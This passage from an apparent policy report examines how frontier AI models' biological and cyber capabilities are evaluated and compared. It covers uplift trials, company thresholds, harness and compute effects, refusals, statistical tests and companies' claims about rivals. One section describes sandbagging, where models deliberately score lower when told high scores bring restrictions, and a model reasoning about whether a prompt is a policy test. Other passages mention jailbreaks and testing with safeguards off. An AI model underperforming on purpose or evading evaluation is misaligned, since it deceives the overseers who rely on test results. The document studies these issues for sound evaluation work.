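| Kimi K2.5 | 75 | 44 | 73 |
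| Human experts | 33 | 22 | 20 |

Every model with a usable score beat the experts' average, but the experts had to solve each problem by writing code, although a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand. Several lost marks through programming errors. The experts' scores also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39% on Screening Evasion, which was well above the experts' average but only at the 54th percentile among them. The results show that models are good at turning well-documented laboratory methods into code, but they are weaker evidence that models are better biologists than the experts.

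Screening Evasion, the task closest to misuse, gives the least complete comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, followed by two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 and the two newest Claude models refused every attempt, so the table doesn't show how well they would do if someone got past their safeguards. A model that refuses may still give some help. When SecureBio ran the same benchmark on GPT-5.5, the model at least partly refused 23% of the Screening Evasion attempts but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

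Liu and colleagues also tested whether the robot code worked outside a simulator. They used a commercial kit for joining DNA and o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model that is not among the eight in the table. A person photographed the robot's work surface for the model, loaded its code and passed back any error messages. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The model did better than it had in the simulator, probably because it could correct the errors it was shown. The results support using simulated scores for this one routine procedure, but a test of one model can't show whether the ranking would hold in a real laboratory.

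### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers need an uplift study, which compares people with and without a model's help, to learn whether models help people do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public study of this kind done in a laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

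Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks represented stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4%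 with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the group with AI models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. That group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, was 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it makes a very large average benefit from those AI models unlikely, at least for novices working under these conditions.

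The benefit appears larger for work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews another 2026 study, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The 4.16 and 1.4 figures measure different things on different tasks, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly.

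Researchers disagree about what held the laboratory novices back. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people usually learn by watching others. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But models also recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' conversations, found frequent incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A more accurate model could raise success rates quickly if bad advice was the main problem, but would help less if the novices mainly lacked manual skill.

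The trial can't rank the models its participants used. They could switch freely between companies and use several models at once, so the researchers could not attribute a success to one of them. Ranking two models would require a separate, randomly chosen group for each, and the groups would have to be large. A standard approximation for the number of people n needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

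Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with each model, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 5% of novices succeeded with one model and 10% with the other, a trial would need about 430 people per group, more than five times the size of Active Site's groups. Each additional model would require another group of that size.

Newer models also appear before a trial of this kind is published. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks after this trial began, and participants gained access to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 less than four months later. The results remain useful as a measurement of mid-2025 models and as a warning against equating test scores with laboratory success, but they do not establish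 an upper limit for the models of late 2026.

### Thresholds that look alike

Developers combine such evidence to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's "High" describe roughly the same situation, in which a model helps people without specialist knowledge. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) quotes OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's "Critical" concern more advanced abilities. The "Critical" entry below follows the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds.

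| Level | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and use, known weapons with catastrophic potential |
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks world-leading specialists | Develop novel weapons |
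| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can work alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process for a regulated or novel one |

The lower thresholds, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, differ in how much of an attack they cover. A model that could help a novice create a dangerous substance, but not use it, might meet High but not CB-1. The higher thresholds, OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2, differ more. A system that could make a known, regulated agent without human help would be Critical but would not necessarily reach CB-2, which is about novel weapons. A government that treated Critical and CB-2 as equivalent could therefore restrict one company's model but not a similar model from the other.

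A company can also change the wording of its own threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once referred to assistance for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the current wording, about replacing world-leading specialists, a clarification. But on a plain reading, a model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing any of its specialists might have met the earlier threshold and would not meet the current one. Mythos 5 may be such a case. It fell short of CB-2, but the *Claude Fable 5* system card says Anthropic believed that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

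Two models at the same level can also differ in ability. Anthropic treats both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, hands dual-use biology requests to Opus 5 because Opus 5 is less capable in biology. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Supporting this claim of marginal capability would require evidence about other companies' models as well as Anthropic's own.

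A company may also assign a high level as a precaution, even if no test has shown the model to be dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. A company that demands strong evidence before it rules out a danger will assign a high level sooner than one that waits for proof of the danger, even if their models are equally capable.

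A model's capability level in one field does not carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, was given that rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines the level by the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, so the rating does not measure a model's abilities in biology.

### A proposed common method

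Companies could make their judgements easier to compare by agreeing on who takes part in a study, what participants must do and how large an effect counts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules for studies involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, also applied the rules to an unnamed model before its release. More than 500 non-experts wrote attack plans, which experts graded and nobody carried out.

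In biology, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have completed a degree in the field. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with its help on the second, another never used it, and a third used it from the start. The researchers could therefore measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. At least two technical experts and two experts on the tactics of violent groups graded each plan without knowing whether the participant had used the model.

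The central criterion is material uplift, an improvement over what people can achieve with public tools. A measure meets it only if the improvement is statistically significant, after a correction for the number of measures tested, and is also large enough:

M₁ − M₀ ≥ 0.1 × R

M₁ is the average grade with the model, M₀ is the average without it, and R is the full range of the scale. The model must add at least one point on an 11-point scale and at least ten percentage points on a probability from 0 to 100%. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Three further criteria concern how often the model gives expert-level instruction, whether it gives practical instructions at all, and how likely the experts think the plans are to succeed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model provides uplift overall only if it meets every criterion.

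In biology, experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction for 19% of the plans written with it, above the 10% criterion. But the model provided no material uplift, and the experts' estimates of success stayed below the required level. The researchers would have flagged the model in all four fields if they had looked only at the quality of its instruction, but only the radiological results met the criterion for material uplift. They then strengthened the model's safeguards, and in a repeat study it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

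The ten-point rule is badly suited to rare events. In biology, the lowest average estimate of the chance that a plan written with the model would lead to the delivery of a weapon was 7%. Even a rise from zero to 7% would fall short of ten points, so a sevenfold increase from 1% would not count. This does not overturn the finding, because the measures for individual stages of a plan could still have met the criterion, but a common method would need a different rule for small probabilities.

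Experts who read a whole plan can consider how its parts fit together, which they cannot do with question tests or single laboratory tasks. This method still does not test whether anyone could carry out the plan. The experts' probabilities are forecasts about attacks that never happened, and they may be far off.

The control group had a search engine but no AI model, so the study measured what the new model added beyond internet search. A government concerned with marginal capability also needs to know what the model adds beyond those already on the market, which would require another group with access to an existing model. If several companies used the same rules but different baselines, they could all report "no material uplift" and mean different things.

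### Why public comparisons are scarce

The most informative biological questions may be hazardous to publish. Liu and colleagues, for example, withheld the prompt for Screening Evasion, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists several other benchmarks that SecureBio keeps private, including World Class Bio. Keeping questions secret also makes models less likely to learn the answers in training, but it prevents outsiders from checking the questions or repeating the results. In cybersecurity, by contrast, researchers can publish old software flaws for others to test on, and a program can check whether an exploit works.

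Developers have also chosen different tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the documents of eight companies in late 2025. OpenAI reported the VCT with images, xAI used the text-only version, and Google DeepMind used a single-choice set of virology questions from SecureBio. Meta reported tests but gave no details, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no biology tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research institute Epoch AI reports that automatically graded questions make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these questions the only evaluations that are easy to compare across companies. The rest depend on each developer's choice of participants, graders and tasks.

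Few automatic tests are available for the higher thresholds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on a later model, emphasises how much the company's CB-2 judgement depends on labour-intensive evaluations. Some of the evidence is also confidential. Homeland Security Newswire reported in July 2026 that SecureBio had reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, which SecureBio called the first review of its kind. Such a review can test the company's reasoning about its own model, but it can't provide comparable evidence about a competitor's.

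SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard that covers models from nine companies, more than a dozen measures and over three years of releases. It runs each evaluation with the same settings for every model and combines the scores into a single index. This makes models much easier to compare, at least on questions and computer-based tasks. But SecureBio also wrote many of the tests that developers report in their own system cards. If one of those tests measures the wrong skill, the developers' results and the independent ones will share the error, and their agreement will seem to confirm results that are wrong.

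## When two models' scores can be compared

SecureBio runs every model on its dashboard with the same settings because a score depends on the test as well as the model. A reader can attribute a difference in scores to the models only if nothing else differed. The models must have attempted the same tasks in the same harness, with the same amount of computing power and the same elicitation, which is the effort made to get the best performance out of a model. Their safeguards must have been in the same state, and the evaluator must know which checkpoints it tested. The tasks must be hard enough to separate the models, and the answers must not have leaked into the training data. Neither model should behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

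Measurements from 2025 and 2026 indicate how much most of these conditions matter, although several come from tests unrelated to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Tasks that can separate the models

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly tied on UK AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks. But on ExploitBench, with occasional human hints, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion about the two models to saturation. Both scored close to the maximum on many of the early benchmarks, so a large gap could not appear there.

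This explanation fits UK AISI's practitioner tasks better than its expert tasks, because GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the practitioner tasks, while both models still failed the expert tasks about 30% of the time. The rest of the discrepancy is probably because solving varied security puzzles takes different skills from turning browser flaws into exploits. Anyone who claims that two models are equally good at hacking therefore needs to say which test they mean.

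A benchmark can also understate a model's lead when that model reaches the maximum score. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, relayed OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored the maximum 100% on ExploitBench, and Sol scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, so the maximum score did not limit Astra's measured lead there.

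Leaked test items distort a comparison when they help one model more than the other. If one developer stopped collecting training data in January and another in June, public accounts of a flaw repaired in March could help only the second developer's model. ExploitBench is open to this problem because, as Epoch AI notes, all the flaws it includes already have patches. Leakage may therefore explain part of Astra's much lower score on more recent flaws.

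The test software, or harness, can leak answers too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding about τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. One of the benchmark's official harnesses gives the model worked examples that overlap with the test. A model tested in that harness has an advantage over a model tested in any other. Evaluators can reduce both kinds of leakage by keeping tasks private, or by using flaws that became public only after both models had finished training.

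### How much the harness matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. It does not test dual-use capability, but it shows unusually clearly how much a harness can affect a score. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published results for two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

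The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. Many accounts of Astra's launch compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The news site TNW made the same comparison and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, but the mismatched comparison overstated it by 37 points.

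OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI trains and sells its models with these features, so it considers a test without them unrepresentative. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model works with the features its developer designed for it.

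For dual-use capabilities, the best available harness is usually the more relevant one, because an attacker can choose whichever works. A fair comparison then has to give every model its best harness. A company that tests its own model in a specialised harness and a rival's in a generic one learns little about which model is more capable.

Using one harness for every model doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a harness may suit some models better than others. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows how many tasks each of three models solved.

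| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | 7 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 18 |

Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra in the OpenHands harness and lost to it in the other three. Only one run per task counted, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, but its 19-task deficit in PI is too large to be chance. The run records suggest some reasons why results differ between harnesses. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a hung command can leave the model waiting for the rest of the run, but GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails several times. It stopped 55 runs this way across the study's three benchmarks, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeating the same incomplete command.

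Kimi K3 solved more than twice as many tasks in its best harness as in its worst. Tests that ran the model in only one harness, including the government tests of its cyber capability, may therefore have understated what it can do.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, although the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) concludes that the size of the effect depends on the benchmark, and recommends testing the same models in several harnesses.

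Even eight points can change a ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding leaderboard on which the six leading models, all in the same harness, were within 4.9 points of one another. Evaluators therefore need to control the harness much more closely to show that one model is slightly ahead than to show that it is far ahead.

### Computing budget and elicitation

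A larger token budget raises most models' scores, and it can also widen the gap between them. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the newer models gained more from the increase. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

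S(T) = S₀ + g × log₂(T/T₀)

S₀ is the success rate at a starting budget T₀, T is the new budget and g is the gain per doubling. Suppose two models both succeed on 40% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but the older model gains one percentage point per doubling and the newer model gains four. At 50 million tokens, after 4.3 doublings, they would score about 44% and 57%. An evaluator who tested only at the smaller budget would report a tie and miss the newer model's 13-point lead at the larger one.

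The token limit has just as large an effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon of current frontier models from roughly two hours to 14. Two evaluators using these different limits could therefore publish very different horizons for equally capable models. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a smaller limit would have made the strongest models look as incapable of a complete attack as the weakest.

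*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period it examined. Evaluators may not have reached that point in cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on UK AISI's short cyber tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

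The effect of a larger budget on answers to biology questions is hard to predict. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger budget added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice. They recommend comparing models at the same budget, over a wide range of budgets.

"The same budget" can also mean several things, including equal tokens or equal cost. One attempt at a cyber range with Claude Opus costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a comparison at equal cost would be much more favorable to DeepSeek than one at equal tokens.

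The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI's figures, as Willison reports them, give Astra 99.2% on a reverse-engineering test, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally difficult, a model that succeeded 70% of the time on a single attempt would get the same score (1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992). Comparing Astra's 99.2% with a rival's single-attempt score would therefore be wrong.

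Repeated attempts raise a model's score more when it is told whether its answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

Equal elicitation is harder to define than an equal budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study from 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a coding benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. If a developer spends months learning how to get the best from its own model and only a few days on a rival's, the rival's model will probably look weaker than it is, even if both face the same tasks and token limits.

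On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 points with hints and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. Without hints, The Decoder reports, Mythos Preview fell only to 9.55, but GPT-5.5 fell to 4.30. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex harness for the test without hints, which may explain part of its drop. Still, the result suggests that a test without human help can understate what some models would do for a skilled attacker, who could supply the hints.

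An evaluator can also overstate a model's ability by adjusting prompts until the model does well on particular tasks and then reporting the score on those same tasks. The AI Security Institute avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and for testing.

### Refusal and inability

Someone who tests a model through its public interface sees a failure whether the model can't do the task or won't. The score combines two quantities:

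observed success = share of requests answered × success rate on those answers

Suppose model A answers 90% of dangerous requests and gets 40% of those answers right, while model B answers 45% and gets 80% of those right. Both score 36%. If a universal jailbreak removed all refusals, and the refused requests were as hard as the others, A would rise to 40% and B to 80%. The equal scores on the public test would have hidden B's ability to answer twice as many requests correctly.

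Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, measured chemical knowledge and compliance with dangerous requests separately in four models that are now old. They tested knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, which made GPT-4o a much riskier product despite their similar knowledge.

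Evaluators can test the underlying model with safeguards off, or the product with safeguards on. Results for the product also depend on how hard they try to get past the safeguards, so they have to report how much time and skill their attempts involved.

The distinction matters most when one model is open-weight. Results with safeguards off describe an open-weight model as attackers can use it, but most attackers cannot reach a closed model in that state. UK AISI and CAISI were right to test Kimi K3's US rivals with safeguards off to compare capabilities. To compare the danger from the products, a government would also need to know how well the closed models' safeguards resist attack.

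The phrase "safeguards off" also needs a definition, because switching off an external classifier leaves the model's own trained refusals in place. Some developers therefore keep what the Frontier Model Forum calls low-refusal models, which have fewer restrictions and sometimes extra training in the capability of concern. Bowen and colleagues criticised Anthropic for not clearly defining the term in its reports on Claude 3 and 3.5. If one company tests a low-refusal model and another only switches off its external classifier, the second company's model may look less capable than it is.

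### Checkpoints and test awareness

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so two evaluators may test different checkpoints under one name. One checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a newer one finished it in six of ten. Chance could explain this difference, since two identical checkpoints with a true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that testing later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates.

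Some developers hope to test an early checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measurements to confirm that the final version has not changed much. The Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques not yet reliable. A comparison based on an early checkpoint is therefore weaker evidence about the released model, especially if the developer kept training the model on the skills being tested after that checkpoint.

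A model may also behave differently if it recognises it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 considered whether a prompt might be "a clue for a policy test". In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

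Sandbagging would distort a comparison if one model did it more than another. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of the tasks, but one deliberately fails a quarter of those it could solve. Their scores would be 60% and 45%, just as if one model were less capable. A model that recognizes it is being tested could also refuse more often than it does in ordinary use, which would make its safeguards seem stronger than they are.

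The experiments are weak evidence of how much sandbagging affects normal evaluations, where nobody tells the model that a high score will have consequences. An evaluator can check for it by running the same tasks with and without clues that they are a test, and by reading the model's reasoning. Unchanged scores are some evidence against sandbagging but don't rule it out, because the model might recognise the test in both versions.

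### Three successes in ten against two

Even if an evaluator meets all of these conditions, chance can still produce a difference. In the first published results from The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished two. Several news reports used these figures to compare the models, among them Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A confidence interval shows how little ten attempts reveal about a model's true success rate. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is:

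[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and from about 6% to 51% for two in ten. The results are compatible with either model being much better than the other. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, they would get different numbers of successes in nearly four out of five such comparisons.

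By the sample-size formula given above for laboratory trials, an evaluator would need about 290 attempts per model to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 20%. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85. At that price, the attempts would cost about $25,000 per model. A government or a large developer could afford this, but the result would apply to only one simulated network.

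A very large difference takes far fewer attempts to detect. CAISI reported that on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20. The Wilson intervals are 0% to 9% for Kimi K3 and 34% to 64% for a model that succeeded on 20. Such a model would have done better than Kimi K3 on 20 flaws and worse on none. If each of those 20 differences had been equally likely to favour either model, the chance of all 20 favouring the other model would have been about one in a million (0.5²⁰).

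The US models may not be equally far ahead at attacking other software. The intervals are calculated as if the 41 flaws were a random sample from a larger collection, but the benchmark's creators took them from a public list of flaws in one browser engine, as Anthropic explains in its account of the test. The statistics rule out luck on flaws of this kind, but an evaluator would need other tasks to find out whether the lead is the same in, say, banking software or industrial equipment.

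### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

A small test will usually find no significant difference between two models, even if one is much better. A finding of no difference may therefore mean only that the test was too small. To claim that the models are equivalent, an evaluator has to show that any difference between them is too small to matter.

The results from The Last Ones fall well short of this. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated by a standard method based on the Wilson intervals, runs from 26 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 44 points in Mythos Preview's. A government could not use this result to justify treating the models as equally capable or treating them differently.

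For an equivalence test, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that it would regard as unimportant. It then calculates a confidence interval for the difference, usually at 90%, and concludes that the models are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides. If both models have the same true success rate p and the margin is Δ, an approximate number of attempts n per model is:

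n ≈ 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

The factor 8.56 gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence at the 5% level. If the true success rate is 25%, each model would need about 320 attempts for a margin of ten points and nearly 1,300 for a margin of five.

The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. The choice also depends on the decision being made. Ten points may matter little to a company choosing a coding assistant, but a rise from 0% to 10% on a realistic attack could matter a great deal to a regulator, because attackers can keep trying.

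Sometimes the claim is only that a rival's model is not much less capable than one's own. The evaluator can then use a non-inferiority test, which has to rule out a large difference in only one direction. With the same ten-point margin, this test takes about 230 attempts per model. The result covers only the tasks tested. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could pass an equivalence test on capture-the-flag puzzles and still differ greatly in their ability to write browser exploits.

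### What a published comparison should disclose

CAISI's assessment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 is a useful precedent, since it gives standard errors, 95% confidence intervals and appendices on its methods. Evaluators can keep hazardous questions secret and still describe how they ran the test. For each model, a published comparison should disclose:

- the tasks or their general type, how the evaluator chose and scored them, and whether they could have appeared in the training data;
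- the exact checkpoint and the date of the test;
- the harness, its tools and any human help;
- the limits on tokens, time and money, the number of attempts allowed and any feedback between them;
- who carried out the elicitation, and how much effort they spent on each model;
- which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get past them and how they counted refusals;
- the number of runs and successes, with confidence intervals and, for a claim of equivalence, the margin;
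- any checks for cheating, sandbagging or awareness of the test.

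## What companies say about their rivals' models

Companies often compare their models with competitors' in launch posts, interviews and testimony, but they seldom disclose enough for readers to judge whether the comparison was fair. They make four kinds of claims about rivals, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would verify it |
|---|---|
| "Ours is the most capable" | Tests of every serious rival on the same tasks, with similar elicitation and the best harness for each |
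| "Ours is no more dangerous than theirs" | A test that rules out a meaningful lead over a model attackers can already use, including after attempts to get past both products' safeguards |
| "Theirs is unsafe" | Separate measurements of what a named version can do and how often it complies, with the same questions put to other models |
| "Theirs was built from ours" | Records of the rival's access to the original, or a statistical comparison that rules out other reasons for the resemblance |

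To argue that its model is no more dangerous than others, a company needs to point to only one comparable rival on the market, and it can choose the strongest. A claim that its model is the most capable is harder to prove because a single better model refutes it.

Companies call their models the most capable mainly to attract customers and investors. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as state-of-the-art on nearly every benchmark it tested. Warnings about danger can also work as advertising. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some observers thought Anthropic stressed safety partly to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology.

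A company says that its model is no more dangerous than others when it wants to release the model or keep it on sale. On 22 June 2026, while US export controls had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, OpenAI released a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it met much less political resistance. A company whose model is restricted has a strong argument if it can show that a rival's unrestricted model can do the same things, and Anthropic argued this about GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Calling a rival's model unsafe can win over cautious customers or lead regulators to act against the rival, while accusing the rival of copying makes its technical achievement look smaller.

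On 30 June, Anthropic claimed a lead over rivals for Mythos 5 and parity with them for Fable 5. Both claims can be true of the same model family because the two models have different safeguards. The parity claim is true only while Fable 5's safeguards hold, since a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards would give a user much of what Mythos 5 offers. Anthropic wrote that nobody had found such a jailbreak yet and that expert researchers were still looking.

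How much a statement should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely the company is to make it if it is true:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | true) / P(statement | false)

A company's statement against its own interest deserves more weight than one that serves it, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a company would call its model the best in 90% of the cases where it is, and in 60% of the cases where it isn't. A reader who started at even odds should then be only 60% confident after hearing the claim. Suppose the company would also concede a rival's lead in 40% of the cases where the rival leads, and in 2% of the cases where it doesn't. A concession should take the same reader from even odds to about 95% confidence that the rival leads.

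### Mythos 5 and its rivals in summer 2026

Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 was the best but named no test or rivals. The table compares Mythos 5 with OpenAI's models on four tests from that summer, one of which OpenAI reported twice.

| Test | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's model | Source of OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 83.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | OpenAI, June |
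| ExploitBench: turning browser flaws into exploits | 78% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.5% | OpenAI, June |
| ExploitBench, later figure for Sol | 78% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5% | OpenAI, September |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line coding | 88.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8% | OpenAI, June |
| The Last Ones: a 32-step network attack | Second | GPT-5.6 Sol: first | UK AISI, July |

The June ExploitBench scores, which come from a competitor, support Anthropic. The security vendor Penligent relayed them in *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's older model, on this test, while using about a third of the output tokens. OpenAI had little reason to understate its new flagship's performance, so this is good evidence that Mythos 5 was ahead at writing browser exploits.

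The lead was small, however. In September, OpenAI reported a score for Sol that was five points higher, which put it level with Mythos 5. A different harness or more reasoning effort could explain the change.

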